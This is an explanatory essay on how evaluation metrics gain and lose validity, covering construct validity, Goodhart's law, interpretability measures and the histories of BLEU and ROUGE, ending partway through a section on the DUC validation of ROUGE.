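# How evaluation metrics become entrenched in young research fields, and what this has cost interpretability

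## What makes an evaluation metric valid?

An evaluation metric is a rule that turns the output of a system or method into a number, so that researchers can compare it with others. Translation researchers use metrics to decide which of two programs translates better, and computer vision researchers use them to compare programs that recognise or generate images. Young fields rely especially heavily on metrics because they have little theory and few finished products to show which methods work. An automatic score that is easy to compute lets hundreds of groups work on one problem and measure their progress. But a field often adopts such a score before anyone has checked how closely it tracks what researchers care about. The check may come years later, when much published work already depends on the score.

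Machine translation, text summarization and parts of computer vision have gone through some version of this. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, is younger and relies on similar scores. Judging those scores requires a few ideas about measurement, mostly from psychology and education, which have long had to measure things that can't be observed directly.

### Constructs and proxies

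A metric's construct is the quality it should measure, such as translation quality, intelligence or a teacher's effectiveness. Researchers can't measure these qualities directly, so they use a proxy metric, which measures something they expect to correlate with the construct.

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) discusses software that American healthcare providers used to pick out the patients who would gain most from extra care. The software predicted each patient's future costs as a substitute for need, on the assumption that the patients who cost most need most. The substitute went badly wrong because costs also depend on how easily a person can get to a doctor, and Black and white patients with comparable needs had run up very different bills. In one such model, only 18% of the patients selected for extra care were Black.

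Validity is the degree to which a score reflects the construct it is meant to measure. Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurements of the same thing give the same score. A bathroom scale that shows 73 kg every morning for a person who weighs 70 kg is perfectly reliable but wrong. Averaging a thousand readings does not help, because every reading has the same 3 kg error.

A scale that adds three kilograms to everybody still ranks people correctly, and ranking is mostly what researchers want from a metric. Errors are dangerous when they differ between the things being compared. Jacobs and Wallach mention that men and women both overstate their heights on dating websites, but men do so more often and by larger amounts. Anyone who used those profiles to compare men's and women's heights would get the gap wrong, however many profiles they collected.

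Unreliability is easier to notice than invalidity. Jacobs and Wallach also describe a New York teacher with 26 years of experience who received 6 out of 100 from a statistical model of teacher effectiveness one year and 96 the next. His teaching can hardly have changed that much. So a metric needs to be reliable, but reliability alone is little evidence that it measures the right thing.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces the standard framework for validating measures of unobservable constructs to the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl in 1955. No single test establishes validity, and Jacobs and Wallach insist that it is always a matter of degree. Two of the usual checks are convergent validity, which requires scores to correlate with other measures of the same construct, and discriminant validity, which requires them to correlate with measures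 of other constructs only as far as the constructs themselves are related.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong et al., 2026) applied both ideas to 56 benchmarks (sets of test questions with a scoring rule), using the results of 53 AI models. BBQ is a benchmark for social bias, but model rankings on its accuracy score matched rankings on reasoning benchmarks more closely than those on other bias benchmarks, so the score may be measuring reasoning. BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that companies report when they release a model.

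Many metrics are never checked this way. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. Of these, 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

### Testing the metric itself

Meta-evaluation means testing a metric, usually against human judgment. Machine translation researchers have done this the longest. For more than ten years, the Workshop on Machine Translation (WMT) has run a shared task in which people and automatic metrics score the same large set of translations, and the organisers calculate how well the two sets of scores agree.

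An example with invented numbers shows the calculation. Five translation systems, A to E, receive these average scores:

| System | Human score | Metric score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 34 |
| B | 75 | 36 |
| C | 70 | 30 |
| D | 60 | 31 |
| E | 40 | 20 |

The two columns use different scales, but this does not affect Kendall's rank correlation, written τ (tau), which depends only on how each column orders pairs of systems. Five systems make ten pairs, and for each pair we check whether the same system has the higher score in both columns, human and metric.

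- A and B: people prefer A, but B has the higher metric score. The pair is discordant.
- A and C, A and D, A and E: both columns favour A. Three concordant pairs.
- B and C, B and D, B and E: both favour B. Three more.
- C and D: people prefer C, but D has the higher metric score. Discordant.
- C and E, D and E: both columns put E last. Two more concordant pairs.

That makes eight concordant pairs and two discordant ones. Kendall's τ is the difference divided by the number of pairs, (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, −1 means a complete reversal, and 0 is the value expected by chance. Pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in the right order, is 8 / 10 = 80%.

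Pearson's correlation measures how close the points lie to a straight line, so it uses the sizes of the gaps between scores as well as their order. Spearman's correlation is Pearson's applied to ranks (first, second, third) instead of raw scores. On these five systems, Spearman's is 0.8 and Pearson's is 0.93. The same metric on the same data therefore gets 0.6, 0.8 or 0.93 depending on the formula, and a reader who sees only "correlation with human judgment" cannot tell which formula was used.

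Most of that 0.93 comes from system E, which is so bad that almost any metric would put it last. Without E, Pearson's correlation falls to 0.66 and Kendall's to 0.33. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) show a similar effect in *Ties Matter*, where adding a single extreme point to a noisy set of scores raised Pearson's correlation to 0.99, while Kendall's was 0.82. Partly for such reasons, translation researchers have moved toward pairwise measures. According to *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026), the official statistic for comparing whole systems at WMT in 2024 was a soft version of pairwise accuracy, which accounts for the statistical confidence in each difference. The human scores have also changed, from crowdsourced ratings to error annotation by expert translators.

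A meta-evaluation is also a measurement that people can game. Deutsch and colleagues took a leading metric and rounded its scores into a few coarse buckets. Every system's translation then got the same score for some sentences, which left the correlation for those sentences undefined. The usual procedure dropped these sentences, which were the hard ones, from the average. The reported correlation rose by a large margin, even though the rounding had only removed information.

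A metric's validity also depends on whether it is used to compare systems or individual translations. A system-level comparison, as in the table above, averages each system's scores over the whole test set and tests whether the averages rank the systems correctly. A segment-level comparison tests whether the metric scores individual translations correctly, usually sentence by sentence. In the 2022 data that Deutsch and colleagues used, each language pair had 13 to 15 systems and roughly 1,300 to 1,900 segments. Averaging over that many segments cancels most of the random error, so a metric can score single sentences poorly and still rank systems well. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) reports that BLEU, a score based on the word sequences that a translation shares with a human reference, had correlations above 0.9 for systems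 and below 0.5 for segments in 2018 data for translation into English.

The best metrics also differ between the system and segment levels. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, 2025) reports that in the 2025 round, large language models did well as judges of whole systems, while older metrics that use a reference translation did better on segments. So it makes little sense to call a metric valid without saying for which use. The impressive system-level figures also rest on only about fifteen data points each.

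### Goodhart's law

Nobody in the invented example was trying to raise the metric score. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that any regular pattern in the statistics "will tend to collapse" when policymakers use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the version most people know: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

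People use Goodhart's law for two different situations. In one, the proxy was imperfect from the start. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write this as M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G the true goal and ξ (xi) the discrepancy between them. Picking the system with the highest M selects for high ξ as well as high G, so the winner is usually worse than its score suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call this the regressional form and point out that it affects every inexact measure. The selection doesn't make the metric any worse, and a new batch of similar systems would show the same correlation between M and G as before.

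In the other situation, optimisation weakens the link between M and G itself. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish several ways this can happen. Selection can push systems into a range of scores where nobody had tested the metric. Someone can raise the score without affecting the goal, as when a teacher alters grades. Or other people with their own aims can adapt to the metric once they know that it counts. In translation, for example, some systems now produce many candidate translations and use automatic scoring to choose among them. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warn that an automatic ranking may be biased toward such systems, and they base the official ranking on human evaluation.

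The harm from heavy selection depends on the errors, especially on how often very large ones occur. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that with normally distributed errors, the positive correlation between the measure and the goal among top scorers fades very slowly as selection tightens. With one kind of heavier tail, the goal stops improving while the measure keeps rising (the weak law). If extreme errors are common enough, and more common than extreme values of the goal, the correlation among top scorers turns negative and further optimisation does harm (the strong law). For heavy-tailed cases, they suggest as a rule of thumb selecting no more narrowly than about the top 49% when the overall correlation is 0.9. By the same rule, selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. These results assume that the error is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong,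 Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption and find that the kind of effect stays the same when large deviations are rare in both the error and the goal.

A metric can also lose validity without anybody gaming it. A scientist has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each. Koltun and Hafner (2021), in *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation*, found that the correlation between physicists' h-indices and the scientific awards they had won (Kendall's τ) fell from 0.34 in 2010 to 0.00 in 2019. They link the decline to changing authorship. Among highly cited physicists, the average number of coauthors per paper rose from 121 in 2004 to 952 in 2019, and every coauthor gets full credit for every citation. Huge collaborations cannot fully explain the decline, since it persisted when Koltun and Hafner removed the scientists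 with the most coauthors. These results don't show that physicists were chasing the index, only that the correlation measured in 2010 no longer held in 2019, after the field's practices had changed.

### Entrenchment

Koltun and Hafner also tested a simple change to the h-index, dividing each paper's citations among its authors. Across four fields in 2019, the modified version had an average correlation with awards of 0.32, compared with 0.16 for the h-index. Other researchers had already proposed many alternatives, but none replaced the h-index. It is entrenched, meaning that people keep using it because others do, whatever its measured validity.

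An entrenched metric may still be worth having. If every group chose its own score, each could pick the one that favours its own method, and readers could not compare results across papers. Changing a shared standard also makes comparison harder. Between 2010 and 2022, WMT's organisers used four versions of Kendall's τ that treat ties differently, so readers cannot simply compare figures from different years. A mediocre metric that everyone computes the same way can therefore be more useful to a field than several good ones that nobody shares. A shared metric is no longer worthwhile when its validity is too low for the comparisons people make, which warning signs such as high scores for trivial methods can reveal.

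### What interpretability researchers try to measure

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes interpretability as the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do, beyond observing their outputs. A neural network turns an input into an output through many layers of arithmetic, and the intermediate numbers are called activations. Engineers design the training procedure, but they do not decide what the activations come to represent.

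A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curved edge in a picture or the fact that a text is in French. Researchers often model a feature as a direction in the space of activations. The further the activations extend in that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. Researchers use several tools to look for this structure or its effects. A saliency map is a heat map laid over an input, brightest at the pixels or words that mattered most to the output. A probe is a small classifier trained on the activations to predict some property, such as whether a word is a noun. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, although the network may not use it.

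A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small extra network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few learned directions. It takes an activation vector x and computes a longer list of numbers z, nearly all of them zero. Each entry of z is a latent, and each latent has its own direction. Adding up the directions of the active latents, each weighted by its value, gives a reconstruction x̂ of the original vector. In a common form, training minimises

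loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₙ|)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows as more latents become active or their values increase, and the constant λ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the error. Researchers hope that each latent will correspond to one feature that a person can recognise, but the formula doesn't measure whether it does. The loss is therefore already a proxy for what they want, before anyone chooses a metric to evaluate the result.

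A circuit is a subset of a network's components that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour, such as continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. They test the claim by ablation, which means removing or replacing components and seeing how the output changes.

Validating an interpretability metric is harder than validating a translation metric. A person who reads both languages can look at a translation and mark its errors. Such judges are expensive and disagree with one another, but they are judging the translation itself. If a latent in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is described as "active on legal language", a reader can say whether the description is clear, but cannot look into the network and see whether legal language is one of its features. Chanin (2026) points out in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that the true features of a language model are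 unknown, so nobody can directly tell how well an SAE has learned them. Repeatable scores do not solve this problem, because an arbitrary function of the latents could be perfectly repeatable.

Researchers come closest to checking a metric against a known answer when they plant features in artificial data. Chanin tests some SAE metrics this way, but the method cannot test scores for written explanations of latents, because planted features have no meaning to put into words. Results from artificial data also apply to real models only to the extent that the two are similar. Otherwise, researchers can compare one interpretability metric with another. Jacobs and Wallach caution that agreement with unvalidated measures can create a false sense of security, and two SAE scores could agree only because both assume that every feature is a single direction.

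## How did BLEU become the standard for machine translation, and what does it miss?

Before 2002, developers of translation software could only learn whether a change had improved it by having people read the output. *Correlating Automated and Human Assessments of Machine Translation Quality* (Coughlin, 2003) describes how Microsoft did this. For each evaluation, four to seven raters from an outside agency scored typically 250 sentences from 1 (unacceptable) to 4 (ideal). The work was slow, expensive and so tedious that raters sometimes gave different scores to identical sentences shown side by side. Small samples made it hard to draw firm conclusions. The ratings also couldn't be reused for the next version of the software, because it produced different sentences.

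In *Machine Translation Evaluation*, Papineni argued that developers had to evaluate their systems constantly and so needed a method that was "cheap, fast, and good". Papineni and three colleagues at IBM had developed one called BLEU (Bilingual Evaluation Understudy). Developers pay professional translators once to translate a set of test sentences. A program can then compare any system's output with these reference translations in seconds, at almost no cost.

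### How BLEU works

BLEU is based on the short word sequences that a machine translation shares with the reference. Researchers call a sequence of n words an n-gram, so "on Monday" is a 2-gram. For each length n from 1 to 4, the precision pₙ is the share of the machine translation's n-grams that also occur in the reference. A repeated n-gram earns credit only as often as it occurs in the reference, a rule known as clipping. If the reference contains "the" twice, the output "the the the the" gets credit for two of its four words. The score is

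BLEU = BP · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

The second factor is the geometric mean of the four precisions, which is zero if any one of them is zero. BP is the brevity penalty. If the machine translation has c words and the reference has r,

BP = 1 if c > r, and BP = e^(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

Without this penalty, a system could get a perfect score by translating only the few words it was sure of.

Suppose the reference is "the committee will meet again on Monday to discuss the new budget", and two systems produce these translations:

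- A: "the committee will not meet again on Monday to discuss the budget"
- B: "the panel gathers again on Monday to talk about the new budget"

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Matching single words | 11 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Matching 2-grams | 8 of 11 | 5 of 11 |
| Matching 3-grams | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Matching 4-grams | 4 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| Brevity penalty | 1 | 1 |
| BLEU | 0.65 | 0.32 |

One added word gives A the opposite meaning from the reference, yet A scores twice as high as B, which is a correct paraphrase. The brevity penalty doesn't affect either score because all three sentences have twelve words. It would multiply the score of the output "the committee will meet" by e^(1 − 12/4), or about 0.14, even though that output has perfect precision at every n-gram length.

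A paraphrase that shares no 4-gram with the reference scores zero, however good it is. So does a three-word sentence identical to its reference, as Coughlin pointed out, because it contains no 4-grams. For this reason, BLEU normally adds up the matches over the whole test set before calculating the precisions, so a few such sentences do little harm. The designers intended each sentence to have several references, so that more than one wording could match, but most recent test sets have only one. Researchers usually multiply scores by 100, so a gain of "one BLEU point" means 0.01 on the scale in the table.

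### The original validation

Papineni compared BLEU scores with human judgments of translations into English from four languages. The correlation was 0.99 for Chinese and 0.98 for Arabic. For French and Spanish, the judgments came from a 1994 evaluation that rated adequacy (how much of the meaning the translation keeps) and fluency separately, and the four correlations ranged from 0.94 to 0.99.

Such correlations were calculated from very few systems. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, say the original Chinese–English ranking had five. Papineni had also deliberately mixed human translations with the machine translations to test BLEU across the whole range of quality. That aim was reasonable, but mixing the two makes a high correlation almost certain.

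For example, suppose judges rate three programs 2.0, 2.2 and 2.4 out of 5, but their BLEU scores are in the reverse order, at 12, 11 and 10. Two human translators are rated 4.4 and 4.6 and have BLEU scores of 30 and 31. Pearson's correlation across all five is still 0.98, because extreme scores dominate it, as system E's did in the earlier example. A correlation of 0.99 on data that mixes human and machine translations is therefore good evidence that BLEU could distinguish a professional translator from the software of 2002, but weak evidence that it could identify the better of two programs, which is what developers wanted to know.

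Coughlin's study a year later addressed the developers' question more directly. It covered 124 human evaluations in seven language pairs, and the correlation between BLEU and the raters' scores was 0.81. The evaluations came in 62 pairs, each comparing Microsoft's system with either an older version of it or a commercial rival on the same sentences. In 59 of these pairs, the raters preferred the system with the higher BLEU score. In two of the three exceptions, the human scores differed by less than 0.01.

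The raters' working conditions may have raised their agreement with BLEU. They saw one reference translation and no surrounding text, and they were not experts in the computer manuals that made up most of the material. Among English–Spanish sentences with a perfect average rating, 69% were word-for-word identical to the reference. Coughlin concluded that raters in this position act like "expensive, slow versions of BLEU". If so, they agreed with BLEU partly because both were comparing translations with the reference, and the agreement is weaker evidence that either measured translation quality well.

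### Government evaluations and tuning

BLEU spread quickly, with help from the US government. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used BLEU alongside human judges in the yearly evaluation of Chinese–English and Arabic–English systems that it ran for a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. NIST also developed its own variant of the formula, whose scores correlated at 0.993 with BLEU's in Coughlin's data. By 2006, according to Callison-Burch and colleagues, conference papers routinely reported higher BLEU scores as improvements in translation quality without showing any example translations.

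Developers had meanwhile begun to optimize their systems for BLEU. *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation* (Och, 2003) introduced the method that made this standard practice. A statistical system of the time considered many candidate translations of each sentence and calculated for each a weighted sum of features, such as how natural the English was and how well the phrases matched the original. It output the candidate with the highest total. Changing the weights changed which candidates the system chose, which changed the BLEU score.

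Minimum error rate training searches for the weights that give the best score on a set of practice sentences. A small change in the weights usually doesn't change which candidate translation has the highest total for each sentence, so the score stays flat and then jumps, and methods that follow a slope don't work. Och's method moves the weights along one direction at a time. Each candidate's total then changes in a straight line, so the program can calculate exactly where one candidate overtakes another. It computes BLEU for each stretch between these points, keeps the best weights and tries another direction.

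If a metric is weak, tuning a system on it can raise the score without improving the translations. Cer, Manning and Jurafsky (2010) tested for this in *The Best Lexical Metric for Phrase-Based Statistical MT System Optimization*, tuning the same system on BLEU and on several rival metrics and asking people to judge selected results. The judges tended to prefer the systems tuned on BLEU, or on NIST's variant, to those tuned on metrics that count the edits needed to turn the output into the reference translation. This was surprising because TER, one of the edit-based metrics, had correlated better with human judgment than BLEU in earlier tests. A metric that ranks finished systems well is not necessarily a good one to tune on, and BLEU was better for tuning than its critics might have expected.

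The same experiment shows how tuning helped to entrench BLEU. On Arabic–English, the system tuned on BLEU scored 46.05 BLEU points, and the one tuned on METEOR, a rival metric that also matches synonyms and word stems, scored 41.17. The METEOR-tuned system led by only 50.92 to 49.65 when both were scored on METEOR. A team that switched to METEOR for tuning would have lost almost five BLEU points at a time when reviewers and competitors compared systems by BLEU.

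### Scrambled sentences and misranked systems

Callison-Burch and colleagues published the best-known critique in 2006. They began with word order, which affects BLEU only through the n-grams that match. Translation A above consists of four blocks:

the committee will | not | meet again on Monday to discuss the | budget

The breaks fall wherever two neighbouring words form a 2-gram that isn't in the reference. Reordering the blocks keeps every match, so "budget meet again on Monday to discuss the not the committee will" also scores 0.65. A sentence of k words with b matching 2-grams has (k − b)! such arrangements, and none scores lower than the original. Here there are (12 − 8)! = 24. Callison-Burch and colleagues took an output from the 2005 NIST evaluation that had 18 words, counting punctuation marks, and ten matching 2-grams, which gives 8! = 40,320 arrangements. For some sentences in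 that evaluation, the number exceeded 10⁷³.

No real system shuffles its output like this, and Callison-Burch and colleagues called the argument theoretical. It shows that translations of very different quality can get the same score, but not that this ever misled anyone. They looked to two practical cases for evidence that it had.

In the Arabic–English part of the 2005 NIST evaluation, the entry that human judges ranked first out of seven came sixth by BLEU. One of its sentences said that Iran's foreign minister "will not attend" a conference because Jordan's king accused Iran of "interfering" in Iraq. The reference translation used "would boycott" and "meddling". The judges gave this sentence 4s and 5s. They gave 2s and 3s to another system's version, which didn't make clear that the minister was staying away. The two versions had similar numbers of matching n-grams.

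With all seven entries included, BLEU explained 14% of the variance in adequacy ratings (R² = 0.14) and almost none of the variance in fluency ratings (R² = 0.002). Without the misranked entry, R² rose to 0.87 for adequacy and 0.74 for fluency. English speakers had produced that entry by choosing among machine translations of each phrase and editing the result. The other six came from statistical systems of the same type, trained on the same data, and most of their developers had tuned them on BLEU. BLEU therefore tracked human ratings well among similar systems but failed on the one entry made differently. Seven data points are enough to illustrate this problem but too few to measure it reliably.

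For the second case, Callison-Burch and colleagues ran an experiment comparing Systran, a commercial program based on hand-written rules, with two statistical systems translating from French into English. They weakened one of the statistical systems by giving it only 1/64 of the training data, which left its BLEU score slightly above Systran's. Three judges then rated 300 sentences from each system, and their ratings showed that BLEU had greatly underestimated Systran. Coughlin had already reported preliminary signs of the same bias.

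A bias like this can influence what researchers work on as well as misrank products. Callison-Burch and colleagues suggested revisiting ideas that had failed to raise BLEU, such as using grammatical structure or working out which sense of an ambiguous word was meant. They did not show that any of these ideas had improved translation, but researchers will seldom find out whether an idea works if they drop it for failing to raise their metric.

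### BLEU for close variants of one system

Callison-Burch and colleagues still recommended BLEU for following changes to a single system, for comparing systems built on similar principles, and for tuning until a better metric appeared. Two versions of one system tend to choose similar wordings and lose about the same amount for synonyms that the reference lacks, so the loss mostly cancels when a developer compares them. Coughlin's 59 agreements out of 62 support this use, subject to the reservation about the raters, although some of those comparisons were with other companies' products.

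*A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (Post, 2018) mainly criticized how people used BLEU, but called the metric a boon to the field on the whole. BLEU, together with larger human evaluations, had accompanied a decade and a half of real improvement in translation.

The same year, Reiter's *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* systematically reviewed the evidence, following a procedure from medicine. Medical researchers are expected to accept a proxy, such as the amount of virus in an AIDS patient's blood, only after studies show that it predicts the outcome that matters. To check whether BLEU met a similar standard, Reiter collected 284 correlations between BLEU and human judgments from 34 papers. He classed correlations of 0.85 and above as high and those from 0.70 to 0.85 as medium, using thresholds from a German medical institute.

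Most of BLEU's correlations for whole translation systems were medium or high. The correlations were poor for individual texts and for programs that generate text without translating. Only one paper compared whole systems' BLEU scores with how well people performed a task using the output, and all of its correlations were low or negative. None of the 34 papers measured the effect on real users.

The correlations also varied widely under almost identical conditions. Reiter listed the results for news translation between English and German from ten consecutive WMT evaluations, 2007 to 2016. For German to English they ranged from 0.12 in 2008 to 0.90 in 2013, and for English to German from −0.43 in 2009 to 0.83 in 2013. The organisers' switch from Spearman's to Pearson's correlation in 2014 doesn't explain these ranges, because all four figures are from earlier years. A likely reason for the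 low early figures is that rule-based systems were still strong competitors and tended to get low BLEU scores, as in the Systran experiment. BLEU's formula hardly changed in those years, but its validity depended on which systems were being compared, so a high correlation one year didn't guarantee a high one the next.

Reiter concluded that the evidence supported using BLEU for its original purpose, helping developers discard bad ideas quickly, but not as the main evidence in a published paper that a new method works.

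### Outliers and small differences

Published papers mostly compare good systems with slightly better ones. In *Tangled up in BLEU*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) used WMT 2019 data to test whether high correlations with human judgments were informative about such comparisons. They suspected that a few very bad systems were inflating the correlations, as the human translations had done in BLEU's original validation.

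To find these outliers, they measured how far each system's human score lay from the median. Their unit was the median absolute deviation, the typical distance from the median, multiplied by 1.483 to make it comparable to a standard deviation. They removed every system more than 2.5 units away. For English–German, this removed two of 22 systems, and BLEU's correlation with human scores fell from 0.97 to 0.81. For English–Kazakh, it fell from 0.85 to 0.58. The correlation for YiSi-2, a metric that uses no reference translation, fell from 0.92 to −0.01 on English–German, so its high correlation had depended entirely on two bad systems. Removing outliers can also raise a metric's correlation. For Gujarati–English, BLEU's rose from 0.83 to 0.97 without the outlier, which BLEU had scored too high.

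Mathur and colleagues also compared BLEU with human scores on small groups of systems. For the German–English systems that people ranked second to fifth, the correlation was a perfect 1. For the top four, it was −1, even though the two groups differ by only one system. They attributed such swings mainly to noise and did not conclude that BLEU fails on good systems. The high correlation in BLEU's original validation, which used only five systems, may therefore also reflect a good deal of luck.

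They then compared differences in BLEU with human judgments for 1,362 pairs of systems, instead of computing correlations. When the BLEU difference was not statistically significant, people still saw a real difference in quality in half of the pairs. When it was significant but under three points, in more than half of the pairs people could not reliably tell the systems apart. Even for differences of three to five points, about a quarter of the pairs were of similar quality. Most papers at the time reported gains of one to two points, and gains of that size were real improvements only about half the time.

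This weakens but doesn't refute the case for using BLEU to compare close variants of a system. A shared bias may cancel between two versions, but their difference in quality is also likely to be small, in the range where BLEU is least informative. Most of the pairs in the study came from different teams, so the study did not directly test variants of one system. The pattern did persist when Mathur and colleagues kept only the researchers' own neural systems, which were more alike. They recommended that researchers replace BLEU with newer metrics and confirm important conclusions with human evaluation whichever metric they use.

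### One name, many scores

BLEU scores are comparable across papers only if researchers compute them the same way, and Post found that they did not. Before counting n-grams, a program has to split the text into units, a step called tokenization. Which n-grams match depends on whether the program treats "rich-text" as one word or several, whether it ignores capital letters, and how it separates punctuation.

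Post scored the output of one WMT 2017 system under several common BLEU settings. The scores for the same translations differed by about one point on average and by 1.8 points for German–English. Ignoring capitalization typically added about another point. These differences are as large as the one- to two-point gains that papers were reporting as progress.

Readers could rarely correct for this. Post checked seven influential papers and could not clearly establish the settings for four of them, including the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. Many researchers also didn't know that the popular 2014 English–German test set existed in two versions, one with 2,737 sentences and the other with 3,004.

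Post wrote SacreBLEU to make BLEU scores comparable. It downloads the reference translations itself, applies one fixed tokenization and prints the settings it used. Researchers who study automatic grammatical analysis had already agreed on a similar tool, a single scoring program that let them compare results across almost thirty years. SacreBLEU does not make the scores more valid, since a good paraphrase still scores badly.

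### What 769 papers did

By 2018, researchers had described BLEU's main faults in print and released a tool for computing it consistently. In *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021) examined whether practice had improved. They read 769 papers that compared translation systems, published between 2010 and 2020 at the main conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics, and recorded how each measured quality.

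"Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research: A Meta-Evaluation of 769 Papers" examined translation papers published at computational linguistics conferences from 2010 to 2020. BLEU appeared in 98.8% of them. In 74.3%, BLEU was the only measure of translation quality, without any other metric or human evaluation, and this share rose to 82.1% in 2019 and 2020. Over the same decade, researchers proposed at least 108 new metrics, with evidence that they agreed with human judgment better than BLEU did. Apart from the papers that introduced them, 89% of these metrics never appeared in a translation paper at the conferences, and only two, RIBES and chrF, appeared in more than two papers. One reviewer in 2017 was suspicious of a paper because it reported METEOR scores and no BLEU.

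Other evaluation habits also got worse. The share of papers that tested whether their differences in score were statistically significant peaked at 65% in 2011 and fell sharply after 2016. Before 2015, researchers rarely copied scores from earlier papers for comparison, but nearly 40% of papers did so in 2019 and 2020, often without SacreBLEU. In those two years, 38 papers (17.4%) had all the faults that Marie and colleagues looked for: they relied on BLEU alone, ran no significance test, compared their scores with copied ones that might have been computed with different settings, and compared systems trained or tested on different data.

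Significance tests would not have solved everything, because they can show that a difference in BLEU is unlikely to be chance but not that BLEU is measuring quality. In the Japanese-English task at WMT 2020, the NiuTrans system scored 26.6 BLEU points and the Tohoku-AIP-NTT system scored 25.5, a statistically significant difference. But the Tohoku system ranked first both in the human evaluation and on chrF, a metric that compares sequences of characters.

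Marie and colleagues suspected that researchers kept using BLEU because they wanted to compare their results with earlier work and felt they knew what a one-point gain meant. Findings by Post and by Mathur and colleagues weaken both reasons.

### BLEU in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still compute BLEU, but they now have more alternatives. Lin and Lensenmayer (2026) write in *JP-TL-Bench* that BLEU and chrF "remain widely used", even though the organisers of the WMT metrics task recommended moving beyond such word-matching scores in 2022. Many evaluations now use neural networks trained on human ratings, or large language models as judges. *JP-TL-Bench* uses a language model to rate systems that translate between Japanese and English, comparing each system's output with that of 20 fixed competitors. Rating one system takes 1,400 comparisons and costs about seven dollars, which is far less than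 human raters cost but far more than BLEU, which costs almost nothing once the reference translations exist.

BLEU still attracts developers who need a score thousands of times, because it takes little compute. *TensorBLEU* (2025) presents a version that runs on graphics processors and scores each sentence while a model is still training. It treats SacreBLEU as the standard for final, published results. Papineni wanted BLEU to provide fast feedback during development in 2002, but Reiter's review found little support for using it to score individual sentences.

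## How did ROUGE become the standard for summarization, and how well does it track good summaries?

Researchers who built summarization programs, like those who worked on translation, had to rely on people to tell them whether a change had helped. From 2001, NIST ran a yearly evaluation called the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), in which human assessors scored programs that summarized news. Lin and Hovy pointed out in *Automatic Evaluation of Summaries Using N-gram Co-Occurrence Statistics* (2003) that developers still had no convenient way to test a program between rounds. They tried scoring summaries with BLEU and then with a simpler count, which Lin released the next year as a software package called ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation).

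### How ROUGE works

ROUGE is a family of scores. ROUGE-N counts the n-grams that a summary shares with a human-written reference summary. Dividing this count by the number of n-grams in the reference gives the recall R, and dividing it by the number in the summary gives the precision P. Lin and Hovy preferred recall to BLEU's precision because DUC's assessors also judged how much of the reference a summary covered. Recall alone favours long summaries, which matters little when everyone writes to a fixed length, as at DUC. Later papers usually combine the two:

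F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

ROUGE-L replaces the n-gram count with the length of the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Recall is this length divided by the number of words in the reference, and precision is this length divided by the number of words in the summary.

Suppose an article reports that a city council approved a bridge on Tuesday.

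- Reference: "The city council approved the new bridge after residents dropped their objections"
- Summary: "After residents dropped objections, the council approved the new bridge on Tuesday"

Both texts have twelve words, so precision, recall and F1 are equal. They share ten words, so ROUGE-1 is 10/12, or 0.83. They share six of eleven 2-grams, so ROUGE-2 is 0.55. The longest common subsequence, "the council approved the new bridge", has six words, so ROUGE-L is 0.50, even though the summary just puts the residents first.

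Changing one word gives these scores:

| Change to the summary | Still true? | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| "approved" becomes "backed" | Yes | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| "approved" becomes "rejected" | No | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| "Tuesday" becomes "Sunday" | No | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

Reversing the council's decision costs exactly as much as using a synonym. The wrong day costs nothing, because the reference doesn't mention the day.

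### The DUC validation

Lin and Hovy used data from DUC 2001, where 11 programs summarized single articles and 12 summarized groups of articles. The assessors wrote the reference summaries themselves. For each part of a reference, they marked the matching parts of a program's summary and judged whether these expressed all, most, some or hardly any of the content. These judgments produced a coverage score, which was not very reliable. In 18% of the single-article data, the same assessor gave more than one score to the same pair of summaries.

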